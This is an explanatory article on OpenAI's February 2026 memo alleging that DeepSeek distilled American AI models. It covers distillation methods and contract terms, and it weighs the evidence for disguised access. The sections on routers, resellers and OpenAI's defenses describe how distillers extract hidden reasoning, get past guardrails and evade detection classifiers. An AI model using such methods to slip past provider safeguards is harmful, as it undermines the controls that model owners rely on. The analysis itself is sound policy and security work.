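# OpenAI's February 2026 memo to the House China committee: what it alleged about DeepSeek

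## Background: DeepSeek, distillation and the accusations of 2025

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, sent a memo to the House China committee, a select committee that the US House of Representatives set up to examine US strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The memo accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of using disguised access to American AI models to collect their outputs and train its own models on them, a practice OpenAI calls adversarial distillation. The accusation was more than a year old. OpenAI, a White House adviser and the committee itself had all made versions of it in 2025, after a DeepSeek model upset the stock market.

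### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. The company is owned and funded by High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang had started in 2016 with two university classmates. The House China committee later put DeepSeek's initial funding at $420 million and noted that it shared High-Flyer's computing cluster, which had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) describes R1 as an enhanced version of V3. DeepSeek trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. R1 writes out its reasoning step by step, in a "chain of thought", before it answers. Very few models could do this at the time.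 The best known was OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024 and in full that December. Unlike o1, both DeepSeek models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights, the numbers learned in training, and run them.

By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. That day, technology stocks tied to AI lost almost $1 trillion in market value, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). The sell-off was triggered by DeepSeek's claim that R1 matched or beat leading American models on a range of tests and had been built for a fraction of the money. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* puts the reported training cost at roughly $6 million, though DeepSeek's published figure of about $5.6 million was for training V3. If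 a few million dollars could buy a model that good, the billions that American companies were spending on chips looked hard to justify. Some of the loss reversed quickly (Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day), but it was still unclear how DeepSeek had built the model so cheaply.

Distillation was one possible explanation for R1's low price. If R1 had learned partly from o1's outputs, then it had benefited from OpenAI's spending on o1, and its price was a poor guide to what such a model costs to build from scratch.

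### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs or judgements of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. A developer first assembles prompts, such as a hundred thousand math problems, then uses software to send them to the teacher and store what it returns. The developer trains the student on this material so that it responds to such prompts more like the teacher does. The prompt "What is 17 × 6?" can illustrate the three forms this material can take.

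The oldest form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described it at Google in 2015; Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, notes that they designed it for image and speech recognition, not for today's language models. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word. Suppose the teacher gives 102 a probability of 0.90, 92 a probability of 0.08 and 112 a probability of 0.02, while the untrained student gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. A standard measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy, −Σ p ln q, where p is the teacher's probability for each candidate and q is the student's. Here it is about 0.74. Training adjusts the student to reduce that number, which reaches its minimum of about 0.38 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The student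 thus learns both the right answer and that 92 is a more plausible mistake than 112. Hinton and his colleagues strengthened this second lesson by flattening the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become roughly 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10.

A developer can also train the student on the teacher's written answers. The teacher then returns only text, such as "10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, so the answer is 102." Training raises the probability that the student gives to each successive word of that text. The text leaves out the 8% probability the teacher gave to 92, but it includes the worked steps, which are the valuable part for a reasoning model because they show how to break up a problem. Toner says that making such synthetic training data is a common use of distillation today.

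The teacher can instead act as a judge. The student writes its own answers, such as "60 + 42 = 102" and "60 + 32 = 92", and the developer asks the teacher to score them out of ten. If they get 10 and 2, the average is 6, so reinforcement learning treats the first answer as 4 points better than expected and the second as 4 points worse, and shifts the student toward the first. The developer can also use the scores to keep only the good answers as training data. A calculator could check multiplication more cheaply, so a judge is worth paying for only where no simple check exists, as with an essay or a long argument.

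These differences matter for the case against DeepSeek because an outsider cannot use every form of distillation equally well. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, points out that a company distilling its own model can use the model's internal probabilities, whereas a covert distiller has only its outputs. An outsider is therefore limited to the methods that use written answers or judging. Companies also usually hide the full chain of thought of their reasoning models, as OpenAI did with o1, so outsiders try to get it indirectly. According to the Forum, they write prompts that demand the reasoning along with the answer, submit draft reasoning for the teacher model to correct, or ask it to explain a grade in full. Nolan adds that o1's visible answers, which were laid out in steps, might have been enough to help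 train a rival.

Press accounts have not always used "distillation" to mean the same thing. In 2025, Bloomberg described it as training on another model's outputs. A Reuters account of the 2026 memo, carried in Tech Digest's *OpenAI alleges Chinese startup DeepSeek attempted to clone U.S. AI models*, describes a stronger model evaluating a newer one's responses. These are different practices, so evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the other.

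No form of distillation copies the model itself. Stealing a whole model would require taking its file of weights, which is several terabytes for a leading system. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now leads a Georgetown University research center, told the senators that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training. She thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind American ones.

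### What is ordinary and what OpenAI forbids

Most distillation is routine. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, Toner notes, and academics distill commercial models for research with little objection as long as they are not building a competitor. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models built on other developers' open models, and said so in its own research. These practices differ from adversarial distillation, which means distilling a company's model without its permission, usually by getting around its access rules.

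Permission to distill OpenAI's models is a matter of contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern ChatGPT and other services for individuals, prohibit users from extracting output by automated means or using it to "develop models that compete with OpenAI." Both rules were already in the version in force when R1 came out (OpenAI, 2024).

A separate contract covers businesses and software developers. They mostly reach the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to a model. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement repeats the ban on competing models, with two exceptions. Customers may use outputs to build a tool that sorts or classifies data, provided it stays in-house, and to customize OpenAI's models through its own service. A retailer could therefore use ChatGPT's answers to train a private filter for customer emails, but not a rival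 chatbot. The agreement also bars customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys, the codes that unlock access.

The ban depends on what the output is used for, not on the technique. On a plain reading, it covers a score from a model acting as judge as well as a worked solution, since both are output. Both contracts also assign ownership of the output to the customer. A company that trains a competing model on answers it has paid for is therefore breaking a promise about their use, which is different from stealing a file, and Toner accordingly calls adversarial distillation a contractual violation. Accounts in Washington commonly use the word "theft", which misses this distinction.

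OpenAI also does not offer its service in China, which was a more basic obstacle for DeepSeek. Neither mainland China nor Hong Kong is on the list of countries where OpenAI supports its API. Enforcement was loose for a time. In June 2024 Reuters relayed a Chinese state-owned newspaper's report that many start-ups in China had been able to use the API to build their own products. OpenAI then warned developers there that it would start blocking them in July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) described this as enforcing an existing policy.

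### The accusations, from autumn 2024 to April 2025

In the fall of 2024, a few months after that warning, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. Bloomberg made this public on 29 January 2025, citing unnamed sources. It reported that the two companies were investigating whether a DeepSeek-linked group had obtained OpenAI's data without authorization. The sources suggested that the activity could have broken OpenAI's terms or been a way around its limits on data volume, but nobody said what the data had been used to train. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Bloomberg.

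David Sacks, a technology investor whom President Trump had just made AI and crypto czar, was much less careful on Fox News on 28 January. When the interviewer asked whether intellectual property theft lay behind DeepSeek's progress, Sacks first said "It's possible," as *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models* reports. He then claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but did not describe that evidence.

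OpenAI's statements that week varied in strength. It told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). In its statement responding to Sacks, it said only that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models." OpenAI declined to give Nolan details of the evidence, but said it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had cut off the accounts behind them. The Associated Press' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT?* (2025) noted that neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence of theft. OpenAI may have been unable to prove it anyway because, as Nolan pointed out, it can see what leaves its servers, but DeepSeek holds the records of what went into its training runs.

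The most detailed accusation of the year came on 16 April 2025, when the House China committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released a report called "DeepSeek Unmasked". Most of it concerns user data flowing to China, censorship, and Nvidia chips under US export controls. The committee also found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy leading American models, in breach of their owners' terms of service. It said DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels to hide their identities.

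The committee based this on what American AI companies had told it. Industry leaders said they had "high confidence" that it had happened. In a letter the committee quoted, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its models' guardrails to extract reasoning, which amounts to training on written answers. They had also, it wrote, used its models as judges to grade responses and to filter and transform training data. OpenAI added that R1's reasoning structures and phrasing resembled those of its own models, and that DeepSeek had probably used open-source models too.

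The claims about extraction and grading are specific, and OpenAI was well placed to know, since the requests would have passed through its own systems. The resemblance is weaker evidence, because a model can pick up ChatGPT's phrasing from text people have posted online. Outsiders could not check any of these claims, because the committee kept OpenAI's letter on file instead of publishing it and released no account records or sample exchanges. All the companies the committee relied on compete with DeepSeek.

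The committee was also inconsistent about how sure it was. The heading over the relevant chapter reads "Potential Unauthorized Distillation". The summary calls the distillation "highly likely" and adds the word "unlawful", although the chapter names no statute and relies on OpenAI's terms. (The clause it prints does not match the wording of the December 2024 version it cites, but both contain the ban on competing models.) The press release, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), states without qualification that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models."

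The committee recommended, among other measures, that a federal agency develop security standards to help AI developers protect their models against distillation. Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, contrasted the committee's report with a March 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which credited DeepSeek with real technical breakthroughs and warned policymakers against attributing its success to theft and propaganda. DeepSeek did not respond to her requests for comment.

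## What the memo says and how it was reported

In the memo of 12 February 2026, OpenAI made five allegations about DeepSeek by name:

- DeepSeek was living off other companies' work, through "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on what OpenAI and other American frontier labs (companies that build the most capable AI models) had developed.
- Accounts associated with DeepSeek employees were getting around OpenAI's access restrictions "through obfuscated third-party routers", intermediary services that pass requests on to a model and can hide who sent them.
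- DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways", that is, with software and not by typing questions into ChatGPT.
- DeepSeek was reaching other American labs' models by a similar route. "We believe that DeepSeek also uses third-party routers" for this, OpenAI wrote.
- DeepSeek's chatbot had "censored results" on topics the Chinese government considers controversial, such as Taiwan and Tiananmen Square.

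All these quotations are OpenAI's own words except "censored results", which is Bloomberg's paraphrase. Taipei Times (2026) printed the same Bloomberg passage with "Tiananmen Square Massacre" instead of "Tiananmen Square", so readers can't infer OpenAI's exact wording from the passage. Bloomberg's report, which Deccan Chronicle reprinted as *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, also quotes the free-riding phrase. Reuters' report on the memo, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026), quotes the sentences on routers and code. The Indian technology site The Mainstream published longer extracts, including the sentence about other labs, in *OpenAI alleges DeepSeek copied its AI models, raises concerns with US lawmakers*.

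The document is a letter to the House China committee titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". Bloomberg and Reuters described a memo they had "reviewed" and "seen", and Bloomberg posted the copy that Toner links to in a footnote to the Senate testimony. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says OpenAI "publicly released" the letter, but the news coverage makes that doubtful. OpenAI declined to comment when Bloomberg asked.

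OpenAI told the committee it was providing an updated assessment of DeepSeek's "evolving distillation tactics" because the company was about to release "a new, more powerful model" at Lunar New Year. The holiday officially began on 15 February, three days after the memo, according to Harici's *Chinese tech rivals ready second wave of AI models* (2026). The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China* (2026) describes a January blog post in which OpenAI had already warned of a repeat of R1's impact. The Express Tribune's *Chinese AI rivals intensify competition as DeepSeek prepares new model launch* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba also had new models coming.

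DeepSeek released its flagship V4 model in late April, not at Lunar New Year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) calls it the company's most significant update since the one that shook markets. OpenAI therefore wrote the memo before it had a new DeepSeek flagship to examine. In 2025, OpenAI had pointed to similarities between R1's phrasing and that of its own models. Bloomberg reported that in the memo, OpenAI cited activity it had observed on its own platform.

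### How sure OpenAI was

OpenAI used a different verb for each claim about access. It wrote "We have observed" about the accounts using routers, "We also know" about the code, and "We believe" about the other labs. The difference between observing and believing makes sense because requests to OpenAI's models pass through its own systems, but for requests to Google's or Anthropic's models it has to rely on inference or on what those companies tell it.

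The claim that OpenAI introduces with "We also know" is harder to explain. OpenAI can tell from a steady stream of near-identical requests that software is sending them, but the code would normally be on the sender's computers, and the sentence Seetharaman and Arámburo quote does not explain how OpenAI learned who had written it. The sentences the two agencies quote also don't include a date, a number of accounts or a count of requests. Anthropic gave such figures when it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies later that month, and Toner called its report the most detailed of those from the three leading American labs.

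### What OpenAI wrote about other developers

OpenAI's claims about Chinese developers in general were broader and more tentative. It had observed "usage patterns from several major Chinese LLM providers", meaning companies that offer large language models, and from some university research labs. These patterns, in the passage The Mainstream quotes, were "consistent with, and would be highly beneficial for, creating competitor models". That wording falls well short of saying that OpenAI had caught anyone building one. A company comparing its chatbot with ChatGPT might also send thousands of hard questions, and a university lab might be doing research with no commercial product in view. (Neither would have been an authorized customer in mainland China.)

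Later accounts did not always preserve the memo's caution. Yusuf Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his written testimony to the same House committee in April, Mahmood (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen behavior "consistent with illegal distillation", but OpenAI's sentence does not include the word "illegal".

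Mahmood also quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", meaning a series of steps for preparing training data and training on it. By Mahmood's account, OpenAI reported that distillers had moved beyond collecting answers and were also using its models to filter data and to imitate the feedback that human raters give. For example, a developer could have a strong model remove wrong or garbled answers from a collection, train its own model on the rest, and then have the strong model grade what the new model writes. OpenAI had already described grading and filtering in its 2025 letter to the committee, but it called the "obfuscated methods" of getting past its defenses new.

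Some of the memo's most quotable charges are general, even though news reports place them close to DeepSeek's name. OpenAI wrote that Chinese models as a group were "actively cutting corners when it comes to safely training and deploying new models." Its warning that safeguards often disappear when one developer copies another's capabilities, which Bloomberg paraphrased, was about distillation in general. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI pointed to networks of "unauthorized resellers of OpenAI's services". That sentence comes straight after one about DeepSeek employees, but the quoted words do not identify the resellers' customers. OpenAI tied distillation largely to China and occasionally to Russia.

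OpenAI placed these allegations within a wider argument about national power. "Infrastructure is destiny", it told the committee, arguing that chips, power generation, transmission lines and data centers will determine which countries can train and run the most capable AI. It promoted its Stargate data-center project, which it described as more than halfway to its goal of 10 gigawatts of US capacity by 2029. It presented the Chinese state, and not only Chinese companies, as a rival that must not advance "autocratic AI by appropriating and repackaging American innovation". OpenAI (2025) had already used the "destiny" slogan in a September infrastructure blueprint, alongside a warning that China was adding electricity much faster than the United States. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI* recounts chief executive Sam Altman telling senators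 that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to applications. The argument has no bearing on whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, but it shows that OpenAI was also making a case for its own expansion.

### Bloomberg's account and Reuters' account

The two agencies worked from the same memo and chose different parts of it.

| | Bloomberg | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised access | "New, obfuscated methods"; an internal review "suggests" that accounts tied to DeepSeek staff used routers | "We have observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" getting around restrictions |
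| Code | A paraphrase that quotes only "programmatic ways" | OpenAI's sentence, quoted |
| Resellers | Networks of "unauthorized resellers" | No mention |
| Countries | China, occasionally Russia | China |
| Safety | Copied models often lose safeguards, with risks in biology and chemistry | Chinese models are "actively cutting corners" |
| Censorship | Taiwan and Tiananmen Square | No mention |
| OpenAI's defenses | Have not eliminated the problem | OpenAI removes users who appear to be distilling its models |

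Bloomberg's report covers more, while Reuters' stays closer to the memo's text. They also differ in how strongly they state the central charge. Bloomberg reports that an internal review "suggests" DeepSeek-linked accounts tried to get around OpenAI's guardrails, while Reuters quotes OpenAI as saying it had "observed" them doing so. The direct quotation is the better guide to what OpenAI was willing to tell Congress in writing.

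Bloomberg also added background that it did not attribute to OpenAI's memo. The article's last paragraphs cover Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, a US investigation into whether DeepSeek bought restricted chips through Singapore, and records of Nvidia engineers helping DeepSeek, all of which bear on how DeepSeek built its models.

The agencies also kept to their different definitions of distillation. Bloomberg's was based on training one model on another's outputs, and Reuters' on having one model judge another's outputs. OpenAI's phrase "obtain outputs for distillation" fits Bloomberg's definition better. The steps Mahmood takes from the memo include both training and judging, so Reuters' definition is too narrow for what OpenAI alleged. The Mainstream attributes an explanation very like Reuters' to OpenAI, but without quotation marks, and may have borrowed it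 from Reuters.

### Did OpenAI say that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs?

According to Reuters' original headline, OpenAI says DeepSeek "trained its AI by distilling US models". In the sentences quoted below it, OpenAI says only that people linked to DeepSeek got around restrictions, accessed models and wrote code to obtain outputs "for distillation". That phrase gives the purpose of collecting the outputs, but does not establish that DeepSeek trained a model on them, or which model.

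The opening sentence of the Reuters story is more careful than the headline. It describes DeepSeek as "targeting" American companies in order to replicate their models and use them for its own training. Bloomberg also described an aim, extracting results "to train the next generation" of R1, and DeepSeek had not yet released that successor. Headlines on reprints varied. The News ran the Reuters text under *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, which mentions only a warning.

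Still, the Reuters headline is a fair summary of what OpenAI believed, though it overstates what OpenAI reported seeing. OpenAI's reference to DeepSeek's "evolving distillation tactics" implies that it thought DeepSeek was distilling, and "free-ride" implies that DeepSeek got some benefit.

FDD and Mahmood used stronger language than Reuters. FDD wrote that DeepSeek had "stolen" OpenAI's intellectual property and had kept stealing from ChatGPT over the past year. Mahmood told the committee that Chinese companies "steal American AI capabilities". In the passages that Bloomberg and Reuters quote, OpenAI describes free-riding and circumventing restrictions but does not mention theft.

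### Whose warning about US investment?

Bloomberg's report warns that distillation could pose a "business threat" to American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies have spent billions of dollars on infrastructure and charge for their premium services, while DeepSeek and many other Chinese models have no monthly subscription fee. In time, according to the report, distillation could also shrink the American lead over China.

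This reasoning appears to be Bloomberg's own. Bloomberg attributes the preceding paragraph to OpenAI ("the company said in its memo"), but gives no attribution or quotation for the warning. The next sentence could mislead a quick reader because it says OpenAI "also highlighted other national security risks", as if OpenAI had listed the business threat first.

In the extracts The Mainstream printed, OpenAI wrote that the best way to hold off China is "continued investment in American AI leadership", together with worldwide use of American AI. Its complaint about free-riding implies that DeepSeek gains from money others have spent, but OpenAI did not claim in those extracts that it was losing customers or investors as a result. It told the committee in the same extracts that use of its newest coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had risen 60% in a week and that ChatGPT was growing by about 10% a month.

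## The allegation of disguised access

Four of the memo's claims concern how people reached American models: accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, routers that masked their requests, code for collecting outputs, and unauthorized resellers. The claim about resellers is the only one that does not name DeepSeek, at least in the words Bloomberg quotes.

How well OpenAI could know any of this depends on what it can see. A June 2026 report on adversarial distillation from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts the available evidence into four kinds:

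- the prompts and the model's answers;
- identity, such as the account's email address, payment card and API key;
- the network address the request came from;
- behavior over time, such as the number of requests and whether many accounts use the same template.

OpenAI can see nearly all of this when a customer uses OpenAI's own API. It may see little or none of it when the customer uses the same model through a cloud company, because the requests go to that company instead. Amazon, for example, promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts or the outputs with the companies that made the models.

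Disguised access mainly hides a user's identity and network address, and it can make patterns of use harder to recognize. It can't hide the prompts from whoever runs the model, because the model has to process them to answer.

### Third-party routers

A router gives a software developer one connection to many companies' models. CNAS lists ordinary reasons for using one: it simplifies the code, can pick the cheapest or best model for each task, and provides a fallback when one provider breaks down. When a request goes through a router, the model's owner may see the router's credentials and network address instead of the customer's. A legitimate service can therefore mask the source of a request as a side effect.

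OpenAI called the routers "obfuscated", which suggests something more deliberate, but the sentences quoted in news reports don't explain how they were obfuscated. The best evidence would be the router company's own records, which can connect a request to a customer. CNAS notes that commercial router companies have no obligation to share these records, and some users run the routing software themselves, in which case no outside company holds any. Without such records, OpenAI would have to rely on similarities in usage. For instance, it might notice that an account it had already tied to a DeepSeek employee stopped sending prompts just as very similar ones began to arrive through a router.

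An engineer in Hangzhou might use a router to get help with ordinary coding. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in mainland China, so the engineer would have a reason to hide that is unrelated to distillation. The network evidence would look much as the memo describes, with a masked source and perhaps a trail leading to Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. But Alibaba also has its headquarters there, and the location wouldn't identify the engineer's employer. The prompts would be more useful, since a request to fix a bug in a payment page looks nothing like a request for worked solutions to thousands of math problems. OpenAI could reasonably close the account for breaking its regional rules, but it would not have caught anyone distilling.

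The case is harder if the engineer works for DeepSeek and the code is part of DeepSeek's training software. This still isn't distillation, because no model is being trained on the answers. But it might break OpenAI's ban on using output to develop competing models, if "develop" covers writing the software that trains them. So an account could belong to a DeepSeek employee, use a router to hide its origin and break two of OpenAI's rules without being evidence of distillation.

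### Code that collects outputs

The claim about code is the most direct of the four because it concerns DeepSeek's employees themselves, not accounts associated with them. It also isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Just Security quotes the memo as alleging that the employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models". If the code was also aimed at Claude or Gemini, OpenAI would have needed a source other than its own records, such as a copy of the code, information from a rival lab or someone with inside knowledge.

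Legitimate customers also collect outputs "in programmatic ways". A retailer's customer-service program, for example, may send thousands of requests a day through the API. A provider has to judge such use by its purpose, which it must infer mostly from the prompts. According to Semafor, OpenAI told Congress that it looks for users who are scoring responses, trying to extract the model's reasoning or generating large amounts of synthetic data.

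Honest researchers do all of these things. For example, a university researcher comparing five models on 2,000 physics problems might use software that sends every problem to every model, asks for the working as well as the answer, and has one of the models grade the results. That is 10,000 requests for solutions and up to 10,000 for grades, all built from a couple of templates. The Frontier Model Forum describes automated grading of this kind as increasingly common in AI research. It says that each distillation method it lists also has benign uses, which makes detection "a significant technical challenge".

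Repeated questions can help a provider distinguish benchmarking from collecting training data. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, which researchers ask again whenever a new model comes out, while someone building training data wants variety and has less reason to repeat a question. But a company can run a benchmark, keep the answers and train on them a year later, and the provider's records of the original requests would look the same. DeepSeek also has an ordinary commercial reason to run benchmarks on OpenAI's models, since it advertises its own by comparison with them.

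OpenAI acknowledged in the memo that "there are legitimate use cases for distillation". It objected to using its outputs to create "imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities", in a passage quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). That distinction is sensible, but it depends on what the customer builds, which OpenAI can't determine from the requests alone.

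### Unauthorized resellers

An unauthorized reseller obtains accounts or API keys and sells access to them. Selling keys breaks OpenAI's services agreement even if every customer is harmless. A provider might suspect reselling when one account seems to serve dozens of unrelated people, or when many accounts share a payment card. Ordinary companies could produce the same patterns if a small company's staff all used one account, or if a large company used a single card for every department.

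The market extends well beyond AI companies. Professors, students, tech workers, independent developers and hobbyists in China all pay for access to American models this way, according to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, a newsletter on the legal and security site Lawfare. Some buyers are resellers who purchase wholesale. Access to Anthropic's Claude can cost 70% to 90% less than the official price. Uren attributes the discounts partly to resellers who sell logs of their customers' prompts and the models' answers to Chinese model makers, which use them for distillation.

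OpenAI might find a reseller with 500 customers whose traffic is mostly coding and translation but includes one stream of difficult math problems with demands for full reasoning. It would have good grounds to think that someone was collecting training data, but it would not know whether that was DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, a graduate student or a second reseller, and the reseller would have every reason not to say. CNAS observes that when distillation is mixed with ordinary queries, model hosts cannot reliably tell the resulting patterns from normal use.

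FDD wrote that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek itself of relying on unauthorized resellers. DeepSeek may well use them, but the Bloomberg report that Deccan Chronicle carried doesn't establish that it does.

The trade in logs also means that a lab could buy recorded exchanges without ever opening an account, so OpenAI could not clear a company just by finding no accounts linked to it. Some of the exchanges in a lab's training data might have begun as a student's homework questions. Uren adds that some resellers charge for a leading American model but send the request to a cheaper one. A lab that bought those logs would not have the outputs it thought it was paying for.

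### From an account to a company

OpenAI's phrase "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" does not establish that the employees themselves used the accounts, or that whoever used them was acting for DeepSeek.

An email address, phone number or payment card can link an account to a person, but not conclusively when people share accounts or buy them from resellers, as many users in China do. The House China committee also said in its 2025 report that DeepSeek's staff used aliases. If so, OpenAI could have missed some of DeepSeek's accounts, and would have needed something other than the registered name to identify the rest. OpenAI did not say publicly what it meant by "associated with", which could describe anything from a work email address to a guess based on similar prompts.

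The second gap would remain even if OpenAI had identified the person correctly. A DeepSeek researcher might, for example, use a personal account to generate 5,000 worked examples without asking anyone. OpenAI could accurately report that a DeepSeek employee had got around its restrictions and collected outputs for distillation, but this would not show that DeepSeek had organized a campaign. The company might still have benefited if the examples ended up in its training data, but showing that would require separate evidence from inside DeepSeek.

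Evidence of coordination would make the lone-employee explanation implausible, because one employee cutting corners would be unlikely to need several accounts acting together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published later in February, describes such evidence. Anthropic reported synchronized traffic across accounts, with identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and said that data attached to the requests allowed it to trace the accounts to "specific researchers at the lab". This is the company's own description, without the underlying records, and researchers can coordinate without orders from management. But it is more specific about DeepSeek's role than OpenAI's phrase "associated with".

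A company can be confident that someone is distilling its model but unable or unwilling to say who. The day OpenAI sent its memo, Google's threat intelligence team reported frequent attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities by private companies "all over the world" and by researchers, according to The Deep View. Google was more cautious than OpenAI and did not name any of them.

The published memo doesn't specify how many accounts were involved, the volume of their activity, or when and for how long they were active. These details matter to the attribution as well as the scale, because a large operation that ran for months would be hard to explain as private initiative.

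OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold some details. Explaining how it recognized the accounts could help the people using them avoid detection, and CNAS advises the US government to leave detection methods out of its public guidance for the same reason. That argument is weaker for totals and dates, which reveal little about detection methods and which Anthropic published. OpenAI may also have shown the committee more in private.

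Some later reports made OpenAI's claims more definite by rewording them. OpenAI wrote of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, while Just Security says that the employees themselves developed the methods of circumvention. The change is small and may be correct, since OpenAI did say outright that employees had written the code, but it turns an inference about who controlled some accounts into a statement about what the employees did.

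DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions about the memo, so Bloomberg's report contains no denial or alternative explanation. OpenAI is in a good position to know that someone was disguising access to its models, and it probably had some basis for naming DeepSeek to Congress. The information it has published is enough to take seriously the claim that people at DeepSeek were involved, but does not show that the company directed them.

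### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI told the committee that it defends its models by checking traffic for signs of distillation with classifiers, which are programs trained to tell suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic. Staff then review cases by hand, and OpenAI bans accounts that it concludes are breaking the rules. The company said it also hides its reasoning models' full chain of thought.

The manual review is necessary because distillers are rare among a large number of customers. If 100 out of a million accounts were distilling, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 distillers and about 1,000 innocent customers. Roughly 92% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own. A classifier that required stronger evidence would flag fewer innocent customers but miss more distillers.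 Toner described this trade-off to the Senate, warning that many ways to clamp down on distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity and create barriers to normal commercial use.

Hiding the chain of thought avoids that problem because it applies to everyone, so no one has to work out who is asking. But it doesn't protect the final answers, or the scores a model gives when someone uses it as a judge.

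When Anthropic banned the accounts it had identified, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. OpenAI reported that, over a longer period, distillation had continued despite its enforcement and the methods had become more sophisticated. CNAS quotes OpenAI's description of a "maturing ecosystem".

OpenAI also told the committee that one lab strengthening its protections is not enough, because distillers will move to whichever provider has the weakest ones. This is plausible, since a developer who wants worked solutions to math problems can get good ones from several companies' models. If OpenAI's models become too difficult to use, the developer can turn to Claude or Gemini. A distiller can also reach a single model through more than one host, so that each company sees only part of the activity. The obvious remedy is for the companies to share information. The Frontier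 Model Forum has begun to help its members do so, but CNAS reports that uncertainty about US antitrust and privacy law slows them down. This was part of OpenAI's argument for involving the government.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put more weight on engineering in July 2026. He told reporters at a company briefing that the public could reasonably care about distillation, given what AI means for national competitiveness, but that "in terms of solving it, ultimately, there is a technical question". Semafor contrasted the remark with OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to get Washington to act, which had already led officials to threaten sanctions. The two positions are partly compatible. If distillers move to the provider with the weakest defenses, a technical solution will work only when all the leading labs adopt it, and they may need the government's help to coordinate.

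Brockman's view has some merit. Distillers can disguise their identities but still have to send the model their prompts, so a better classifier could catch them whatever route they took. By contrast, Just Security calls private defenses "triage" because they impose no real penalty on the companies that benefit. Uren doubts that government action short of an outright ban would do much better, because so many ordinary customers in China are willing to pay for access and the resellers who serve them would adapt.

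## The allegation that the outputs trained DeepSeek's models

Proof that DeepSeek's staff collected millions of answers from OpenAI's models would not prove that DeepSeek trained its released models on them. AI companies gather much more data than they use. A team might train a small test model on the answers, find that they don't help and discard them. It might also use them only to compare its own chatbot with ChatGPT, or to train an experimental model that the company never releases.

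Testing the claim also requires knowing which model it refers to. DeepSeek has released V3, R1, several updates to both, and V4. An answer ChatGPT wrote in the summer of 2025 could have helped train V4, but not the original R1, which upset the stock market in January of that year.

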